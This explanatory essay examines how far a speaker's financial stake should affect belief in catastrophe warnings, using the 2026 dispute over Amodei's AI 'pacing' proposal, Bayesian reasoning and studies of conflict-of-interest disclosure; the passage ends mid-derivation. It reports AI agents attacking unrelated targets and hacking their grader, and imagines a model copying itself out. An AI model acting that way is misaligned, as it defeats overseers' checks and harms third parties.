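# Acting on catastrophe warnings from interested speakers: should motive affect the policy response?

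## What is the dispute, and which questions does it run together?

An interested speaker is someone who gains or loses money, power, status or influence depending on whether other people believe a claim. Warnings of catastrophe often come from interested speakers, because the people who understand a dangerous technology best tend to be those who build it, sell it or campaign against it. A government that hears such a warning has to judge both the warning, which is the factual claim that a serious harm is possible or likely, and the remedy, which is the policy the speaker proposes. How much the speaker's motive should count in either judgment became a practical question in September 2026, when the heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies asked for limits on the speed of their own industry and critics answered that the limits would serve those companies.

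### The basic terms

The companies at the centre of the dispute build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. They include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Developers make frontier models in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model until it predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. The model acquires its general abilities during pretraining. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and longest stage. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and to work as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

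Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do that research better. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. The worry is that if models improve faster than people can study them, people may lose control before anyone notices. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the risk that capabilities outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

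### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the employees' phrase on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he gave two reasons.

One is the speed of AI progress, which he wrote had been "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He said recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and thought it could outrun human understanding and control if nobody checked it. The evidence he cited comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their own work, so a reader who distrusts the companies has reason to ask for independent evidence.

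The other reason is an incident that outsiders have examined. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Amodei, citing an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei's warning is a projection from this attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment (a gap between what a system pursues and what its developers intended) could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The projection depends on capabilities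 continuing to rise quickly and on alignment, the work of closing that gap, not catching up.

Amodei also had to explain why he had not asked for this earlier, since an open letter had called for a pause in 2023. He answered that extra time would have been of little use then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believed that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gave developers even a year or two more before models reach critical levels of capability, and if they used that time to work on alignment.

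His remedy is pacing, which he distinguished from a halt. Training goes on, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.
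2. Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may settle among themselves.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

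The further steps are more ambitious than the word "pacing" suggests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article critical of the plan, reports that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree on limits, and set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He was therefore asking for cooperation with a country he also wanted to hold back.

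Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own. The plan also calls for coordination among companies and governments, which binds nobody until others agree to it, and most of the dispute has been about that part. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". A supporter can read this as the reason companies might accept the plan, and a critic as a fair description of who benefits.

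### The first responses

The heads of Anthropic's main competitors agreed within two days, but to different things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. A day later he added that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", which commits him to no particular policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to settle, and connected it with his own company's proposal for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

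President Donald Trump refused an AI slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' concerns "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He used the word "hoax" on 14 September in a live telephone call with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who has dismissed AI risks as overblown. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, spoke of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Vice President JD Vance was milder and acknowledged risks that need consideration. China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" and asked for open and inclusive development, as NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports.

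Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, objected on narrower grounds. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him as saying that each laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to slow down when safety requires it, because users will not want misaligned agents and the law makes companies liable for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. But Zuckerberg also called independent evaluators "industry best practice", so he largely agrees with Amodei on the first step of the plan, though he disagrees with him on the second.

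Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he set out principles for federal legislation and announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

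### Four questions in one quarrel

People in this dispute often seem to contradict one another when they are answering different questions: whether the warning is true, whether the speaker is sincere, whether the remedy is good, and who should hold power under it.

Suppose that a maker of flood barriers tells a town that its levee will fail in the next great storm. The company offers to supply barriers and to decide which streets get them. The levee may be weak even if the company doesn't believe its own warning and only wants the sale. The company may also be sincere but have misread its survey. If the levee is weak because water seeps beneath it, putting barriers on top won't help, even though the warning is true. If the barriers would work, the town may still want its elected council to choose the streets. And the council may be the right body to run the scheme even if the scheme turns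 out to be a waste of money. The town therefore faces four separate questions, and can answer yes to one and no to another: whether the company is sincere, whether its warning is true, whether the barriers are worth buying, and whether the right body would decide where they go.

The critics of September divide along these lines. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is a recipe for the worst outcomes and grants that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects on grounds of power, because he does not think the industry should regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning. The Blaze's opinion article *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) accepts that AI poses real risks but rejects the remedy because large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers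 can. Sacks doubted the motive ("stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic"), but in the same posts he supported any company that slowed down by itself because its unreleased models were frightening, which leaves open the possibility that such models are frightening.

Trump's word "hoax" is a judgment on the warning, or on the honesty of those who give it, but his argument was about the companies' interests. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. The executives' motives may be puzzling, but they have no bearing on what a swarm of agents could do to the internet. Trump's argument is also hard to reconcile with what Sacks said, because Trump assumed that strong rules would ruin the companies, while Sacks assumed that rules would protect them from newer rivals. They might both be right about different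 rules, but the same rule can hardly do both to the same company. If Trump's assumption is correct, Amodei has asked for something that would hurt his own firm.

Commentators who tried to stay neutral sometimes ran the questions together too. The headline of Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* presents a safety pause and a strategic retreat as alternatives, though the call could be both. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto places the readings of Amodei's essay on a spectrum, from a marketing ploy before a share listing to the view that pacing is nowhere near enough. But one person could hold both views, since the first is about sincerity and the second is about the remedy. Alberto keeps these two questions apart when assessing the essay, taking Amodei's worries at face value and looking for faults in the plan.

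The same evidence can also bear differently on a speaker's sincerity and on the truth of his warning. In November a group reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). To someone who doubts Amodei's sincerity, this looks like proof that he does not mean what he says. It is also what we would expect if his first reason were right, so it lends some support to the warning while damaging his reputation.

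### Who has a stake

Almost everyone who spoke in the autumn of 2026 had something to gain or lose, on both sides of the argument.

| Kind of speaker | Examples | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of companies that favour pacing | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis | The value of the company, and rules that might suit firms already at the front |
| Rival firms that oppose coordination | Zuckerberg's Meta | Freedom to catch up, without standards that competitors have shaped |
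| Employees, present and former | The 1,171 signatories; Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a public warning | Pay and shares for those who stay, public standing for those who leave |
| Investors | Sacks | Returns on AI companies, old or new |
| Chip sellers | Huang's Nvidia | Orders for the hardware that trains and runs the models |
| Campaign groups | The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter | Donations, attention and influence over policy |
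| Academics | Researchers on AI risk, and scholars who criticise the industry | Grants, readers, and a reputation tied to earlier positions |
| Politicians | Trump; Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the AI companies | Votes, control over the industry, and credit for beating China or for restraining business |

The last column lists interests, which anyone can observe in a contract, a shareholding or an election. A motive is a person's reason for speaking, and an observer has to infer it. The inference is rarely simple, because one speaker can have conflicting interests. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data-centre capacity. He therefore profits when Anthropic does well and might lose business if it trained less. But he also runs a competitor, which a slower frontier would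 give time to catch up. Saying "Dario is right" could serve either interest, or neither. Altman, on the day he endorsed the essay, told Fortune that a stock-market listing for OpenAI in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given the growing concern about AI safety. Delaying the listing meant putting off a large sum of money, though it may also have spared OpenAI from selling shares in a nervous market.

Outside assessors don't sell AI models, but they also have a stake. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of the essay, lists "METR’s monopoly on trust" among its topics. Much of Amodei's warning rests on the Hugging Face attack, which METR investigated, and he named METR as an example of the evaluators companies should admit. If governments made his first step compulsory, METR could gain access and influence from the response to a danger for which it supplied part of the evidence.

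## Should a speaker's motive change how far a warning is believed?

A listener who refused to hear anyone with a stake in AI would have almost nobody left to consult. The alternative taught in logic textbooks is to ignore the speaker and judge the statement. That works well for some statements but badly for Amodei's claim that AI progress has been "drastically faster" since the summer, because much of the evidence is inside the companies and outsiders have to decide whether to believe the people who report it.

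### When is it a fallacy to mention an interest?

The genetic fallacy is the inference that a claim must be false because of where it came from. A child who first hears that the earth is round from a habitual liar would commit this fallacy by concluding that the earth is flat. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes the closely related circumstantial ad hominem as a reply that attributes an opponent's position to a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias. Sacks used it when he said that the motive for slowing down was not purely altruistic. People also use it when they answer Jensen Huang's dismissal of AI risk by pointing out that he sells AI chips.

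Introductions to logic usually list rejecting a claim because of facts about the speaker among the fallacies of relevance, which are arguments whose premises, even if true, have no bearing on their conclusions. The encyclopedia entry *Ad hominem* gives the example of a daughter who rejects her father's warning about smoking because he smokes. He is inconsistent, but smoking might still cause disease. Critics make the same mistake if they conclude that the danger Anthropic warns about is unreal because Anthropic itself has sped up.

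Hitchcock thinks the textbooks are wrong to treat the ad hominem as a fallacy at all. The philosopher Douglas Walton took a middle position. According to Scientific American, he held that fallacies of this sort are corruptions of good arguments. In his view, attacks on a person are usually fallacious, but they are legitimate when the criticism bears directly or indirectly on the point at issue. If a witness in a fraud trial has taken money from the defendant, the jury should hear about it, because the jurors didn't see what happened and depend on the witness's account. If the same witness presents a geometry proof, the money has no bearing on whether the proof is valid.

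Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss a different kind of personal attack, in which one party claims that the other's situation makes it inappropriate for them to take a certain view or make certain criticisms. A critic makes this kind of attack by saying that Anthropic, as the company in the lead, has no business asking everyone to slow down. The objection is to Anthropic's standing and gives no reason to doubt the warning.

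### Arguments and testimony

Walton's test is easier to apply once we separate arguments from testimony. A listener can check the premises and reasoning of an argument, which is equally sound whoever presents it, but can accept testimony only on the speaker's word. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that someone who doubts the credibility of a statement made on a person's say-so is responding to a statement, not an argument. The speaker offered his own credibility as support, so it is fair to examine it.

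Amodei's essay contains both argument and testimony. His explanation of why a pause in 2023 would have achieved little is an argument, since it depends on what that year's models could do, and researchers outside Anthropic used those models. His description of the speed of work inside Anthropic is testimony. His botnet projection combines METR's testimony about the Hugging Face attack with an inference about how fast capabilities will rise. A reader who gives Amodei's word no weight can therefore still assess his argument about the pause and his botnet projection.

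Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want readers to set motive aside when judging whether a warning is true. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that the race to build machines smarter than people is likely to kill everyone. The book's website addresses the charge of self-interest in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* and answers "No". Executives may be drumming up hype, or posing as the responsible ones in front of lawmakers, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that such questions "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". Whether it is profitable to talk about a danger doesn't determine whether the danger is real.

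A speaker's motive doesn't change the facts or the strength of an argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will develop drives of its own, that it will probably pursue ends nobody intended, and that a superintelligent machine would have the means to kill us all. A reader can look for weak steps in that argument without knowing who wrote it, and no step would become stronger or weaker if OpenAI had secretly paid for the book.

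The answer is different for testimony. Suppose a company announces that a model it has not released tried to copy itself to an outside computer during a test. The company's motives don't change whether this happened, but they should affect whether an outsider believes it, because the outsider has to judge how likely the company would be to say so if it hadn't happened. The paper is right that motives don't affect the danger, but its further claim that they tell us hardly anything about the danger is doubtful. It does concede that questions about money can tell us "a little about how much to trust the CEOs". How much that trust matters depends on how much of the evidence only the companies have seen, which may be nearly all of it for unreleased models.

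Yudkowsky and Soares also use motives as evidence when it suits their case. They say that they and other researchers warned about this race before the companies existed, "with zero corporate incentives", and that they told Altman and Musk before the founding of OpenAI that the idea seemed foolish. They also list people outside the industry who have voiced concern, among them the late Pope and Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2023 put the chance that AI will kill us all at "maybe, like, 15 percent". The lack of a corporate motive makes these people more credible only if motives should affect belief. I think they should, at least where the reader is taking someone's word for something, although Yudkowsky and Soares have their own stake in book sales and in the standing of a cause they have argued for over many years.

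### How far should a warning move the listener?

The speaker's interest therefore matters for testimony, and an example shows how much. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless. A disinterested expert examines them all and warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the harmless ones. She gives 90 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so when she warns, the chance of danger is 90 in 180, or 50%.

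If 100 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, and an expert who gains from alarm warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the harmless ones, he gives 90 correct warnings and 540 false alarms. His warning therefore raises a listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 10% to about 14% (90 in 630). An expert who warns about all 1,000 gives 100 correct warnings and 900 false alarms, so his warning leaves the estimate at 10%.

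The number that separates these speakers is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a statement is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a short form that uses it:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The disinterested expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9, which raises those odds to 9 to 9, or even odds. The interested expert's warning has a ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, which raises them only to 1.5 to 9.

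| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Interested in alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 14% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Warns more when there is no danger | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | about 7% |

A listener who completely distrusts a speaker should treat him as the expert who always warns, whether or not there is danger. The warning then gives the listener no reason to raise or lower his prior, the probability he assigned to catastrophe before hearing it. People who dismiss a warning as self-serving often behave as though they had learnt that the technology is safe, when they have learnt only that this speaker's warning is uninformative.

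The last row of the table is the exception. A warning is evidence of safety only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is nothing to fear. This could happen if a company with a weak product boasted about its dangers to make it look powerful, while a company with a dangerous product kept quiet to avoid regulation. But a critic who argues that there is no danger because companies profit from alarm has to show that companies follow this pattern, or provide independent evidence of safety. Trump would need to do one or the other to justify the word "hoax."

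The same reasoning applies to people who reassure us. Suppose a chip seller calls a technology safe in 90% of the cases where it is safe and, because alarm would hurt his sales, in 60% of the cases where it is dangerous. His reassurance lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 7%. A disinterested expert who wrongly reassures us in only 10% of the dangerous cases would lower it to about 1%. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because of his shareholding ought to discount Huang's optimism in the same way. A warning that goes against the speaker's interest can also be much stronger evidence than one that serves it.

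Sincerity matters less to this calculation than to the public debate. The likelihood ratio depends on how often a speaker would warn if there were no danger. He might do that because he lies, or because years of working on AI risk have led him to see it everywhere. A sincere speaker with a strong bias can therefore be less informative than a cynic who lies only occasionally. Proof that Amodei means every word would rule out lying, but his warnings could still be false alarms caused by bias.

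A listener's prior belief often matters more than his opinion of the speaker. If two people both give an interested speaker's warning a likelihood ratio of 1.5, one who began at 1% moves to about 1.5%, while one who began at 30% moves to about 39%. They could agree about Amodei's reliability and still disagree about AI, because they had formed different views of the arguments and incidents before he spoke. How high the probability must be before a government should restrict a technology is a separate question that depends on what would be lost by acting and by waiting.

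Agreement among interested speakers is also evidence, but it is weaker when they did not reach their conclusions independently. If four independent speakers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, gave the same warning, the ratios would multiply to about 5 and the probability would rise from 10% to 36%. Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis were not independent. Three of them were responding to the fourth's essay, they had read many of the same reports, and they run companies with similar interests. Their agreement should therefore raise the probability more than a single endorsement would, but much less than four independent ones would.

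All the percentages in these examples are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often the head of an AI company would warn of catastrophe if none were coming, and reasonable people could put the figure at 20% or at 80%. We can't use the arithmetic to decide who is right, but we can use it to see that they disagree about this figure.

### Interest in the choice of evidence

So far the speaker has only chosen whether to warn. A company also chooses which questions to study and which results to publish, so its interest can distort its argument even when every premise is true.

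Suppose a company runs twenty tests for dangerous behaviour and its model misbehaves in two of them. If the company wants to alarm people, it can publish full records of only those two. Outside experts who check the records will find nothing wrong with them, but they can't tell whether the model failed two tests out of two or two out of twenty. A company that wants to reassure people can publish equally accurate records of only the other eighteen. The rule that an argument stands on its own therefore holds for the reasoning, but when the speaker selected the evidence, the reader is trusting the speaker to have selected it fairly.

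Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. A sponsor can influence a study without anyone inventing data. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero of the University of Sydney and her co-authors say that sponsors can influence how researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, and analyse the data, as well as which results they report and how much "spin" they put on the conclusions.

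In 2017, Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The review gathered 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as the others did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 40% of the other studies favoured a product, about 51% of the industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

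The usual signs of poor research did not explain the difference. Lundh and his colleagues found no difference between the two groups in how they randomised patients or followed them up. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, but their conclusions matched their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83). The reviewers inferred a bias that standard checks don't catch. Companies may prefer to pay for trials of products that they already have good reason to expect will work, which might explain some of the original difference, but not why the conclusions fit the results less well.

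The size of the effect varies by field. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the maker of the drink had paid for the study. Among the 35 studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did.

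These findings support discounting claims from interested speakers, but applying them to warnings about AI requires some care. Makers of drugs and drinks profit from good news, so the closest parallel in AI is a company's assurance that its model is safe. Before applying the findings to a company's warning, we would have to establish that companies profit from alarm. Even within medicine, there is little evidence on reports of harm. The Cochrane review had four papers on that question, and the interval around its estimate, 0.64 to 2.93, is compatible with sponsors reporting harms either more or less favourably than others. The bias of an AI company could also be larger than the medical figures suggest, because drug trials have comparison groups and often blinding, whereas the head of an AI company who describes an unreleased model works under no such constraints.

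### Do people discount by the right amount?

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested how much an accusation of self-interest weakens a scientific claim. They gave 439 American college students claims that were fictitious or unfamiliar, so that nobody would have firm opinions about them. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Each claim came from a named scientist. Some appeared alone, and others came with a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. The students rated the claim itself from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). A second experiment repeated the test on 199 adults from across the United States.

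| Attack | Average loss of support, students | Average loss of support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in earlier research | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist had a degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
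| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences among the top four attacks were no larger than chance could explain, and the last two attacks had no reliable effect. The researchers had expected attacks on the evidence to do more damage than attacks on the person, but a consulting contract hurt a claim about as much as fabricated data did.

It was reasonable for participants to lower their support when they heard about the contract, because they had only the scientist's word to go on. The size of the drop is harder to defend. A study with made-up data gives the claim no support, but a scientist who took a fee still has real data, which may be sound. It is also odd that a reputation for sloppy work made so little difference, since careless work can be just as misleading as work biased by money.

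Some participants may even have believed a claim less after hearing that a scientist had made it than they did before. The average rating for one of the claims, when it appeared alone, was 3.03. Adding the students' average loss of 0.59 for a conflict of interest gives 3.62, which is just past the midpoint of the scale, on the side of opposition. They might have taken the scientist's interest as evidence against the claim, or they may have found the claim implausible from the start. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody rated a claim without first hearing that a scientist had made it.

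Accusations of this kind are common in real disputes. Barnes and his colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites claim that medicine is full of conflicts of interest. Many such conflicts exist, as the Cochrane review shows, but vaccines still work.

Doctors have more training in judging evidence than the people in these experiments. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues asked 269 internal medicine specialists to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's quality and its funding note, which named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or mentioned no outside funding. The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs from the better trials. But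 when the note named a drug company, they rated the same trial as less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. NEJM Clinician notes that they trusted NIH trials most. Aaron Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down high-quality and low-quality company-funded studies by similar amounts.

Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of NEJM, which had published the study, thought this was a mistake. He wrote that doctors should base their decisions on the quality of the information in the full report, which in effect meant treating a trial as an argument. A contributor to the journal's blog disagreed in *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), because running a trial involves far more decisions than an article can describe. A trial can look rigorous even if the company compared its drug with a weak alternative or left its negative studies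 unpublished. On this view, a published trial is partly testimony, however good its methods are.

The Cochrane review supports the blogger's view, because it found a bias in sponsored trials that the standard measures of rigour miss. Doctors therefore have some reason to discount even rigorous sponsored trials. If sponsors influenced results mainly through bad methods, doctors would be wrong to discount a rigorous trial as much as a poor one. The discount should shrink when sponsors have to register their trials in advance, name the outcomes they will measure and publish whatever they find, because they can then make fewer hidden choices.

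Other experiments found that professionals hardly react to a disclosed interest. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, reports that a note about industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they found a trial of a fictitious drug. Psychiatrists who received visits or money from drug companies found the trial more credible than their colleagues did, which suggests that the listener's own interests also matter. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among French general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 838 reviewers at a working medical journal to see or not see the authors' declared conflicts, across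 1,480 manuscripts. The declarations changed neither the reviewers' recommendations nor their ratings of the papers' methods, conclusions and objectivity, according to Maderer (2019).

The results may differ partly because Kesselheim's doctors knew the study was about funding, which would have drawn their attention to it, while the journal's reviewers were doing their normal work. The reviewers also had whole manuscripts to examine, while Barnes's participants had one sentence and a name. People may rely most on a speaker's interest when they have little else to go on. That would be sensible up to a point, but it would make accusations of self-interest most powerful in technical disputes that the public can't follow. None of these experiments concerned AI companies, so applying the findings to them is a guess.

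### Does it help to disclose the interest?

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let the listener adjust. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that this can leave the listener worse off. In their experiment, 147 students played a game about the value of jars of coins. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for guessing closer to its value. "Advisors" examined the jar closely and sent each estimator a suggestion. In one group, the advisors earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other groups, they earned more when it was too high, and only some of their estimators were told about this conflict.

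Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the advisor's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
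| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration in the advice. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Their errors grew and their earnings fell, although the fall in earnings was just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The average guess in the disclosed group, $18.14, was almost exactly right only because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice pushed the average up. Individual guesses were scattered widely around the true value.

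Because of that flaw, the researchers ran another experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses, which participants could judge better. Advisors without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested about $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly, but they still earned less than those who hadn't known about the conflict.

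Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisors' behaviour. An advisor who expects listeners to discount his advice may exaggerate to compensate. He may also feel that listeners who have been told of his conflict of interest are responsible for themselves, which the researchers call moral licensing. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) supports the moral licensing explanation with a follow-up in which participants judged biased advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came before it.

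Listeners tend to start from the number they have heard and adjust too little, even when they know that the source is bad. To correct for a conflict of interest, they also need some idea of how it changes advice, and most have none. Disclosure can also create social pressure to follow the advice. In another experiment that Loewenstein and his co-authors describe, advisors could win a prize by steering people towards the worse of two lotteries. When an advisor recommended that lottery, 52% of listeners followed the advice if he said nothing about his interest, and 81% did if he disclosed it. Those told of the interest said that they trusted him less but felt uncomfortable turning him down, because a refusal would have implied that he was corrupt. The effect weakened when listeners could choose in private or had time to think.

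Disclosing a conflict of interest can sometimes reduce bias. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisors understood their role as putting clients first, and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. Loewenstein and his co-authors found that listeners gave conflicted advice less weight when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, but only if both were accurately labelled and the bias was obvious. Those conditions would not be met if a government official heard from an AI company a month before hearing from an independent assessor.

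Cain and Banker (2020) are sceptical of the more encouraging experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas in medicine the bias is often unintentional. If AI executives' bias is also often unintentional, a listener who knows that Amodei owns shares in Anthropic still won't know how much to discount his warnings, especially if Amodei believes them himself.

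## What makes a warning from an interested speaker credible?

The estimators in Cain's experiments did badly partly because they could not tell how large their advisors' bias was. Economists have studied an easier case, in which the listener knows exactly how far the speaker's wishes differ from his own, but even then he loses much of the information.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk consists of statements that cost the speaker nothing and that the listener cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard model of it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose that the danger of a technology is a number between 0 (harmless) and 1 (catastrophic), with every value equally likely. An expert sees the number and sends a message to a government, which then chooses how strictly to respond. The government wants a response equal to the danger. The expert wants one that is higher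 by a fixed amount, b. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one he wanted, so a large miss hurts much more than a small one:

government's loss = (response − danger)²

expert's loss = (response − danger − b)²

Suppose b is 0.1. If the danger is 0.4, the government would like to respond with 0.4 and the expert would like 0.5. If the government took his word, he would report 0.5. Knowing this, it would subtract 0.1 from whatever he reported, and he would then report 0.6. The expert can't credibly report exact figures, because he always gains by raising them slightly.

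Vaguer messages can. Suppose the expert says only "low" or "high", and "low" means that the danger is below some cut, x. A government that hears "low" knows that the danger lies between 0 and x, and its best response is the midpoint, x/2. If it hears "high", its best response is (1 + x)/2. The expert will use the two words honestly only if he is indifferent between these responses when the danger is exactly x. At that point he wants x + b, which must therefore lie halfway between them:

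x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

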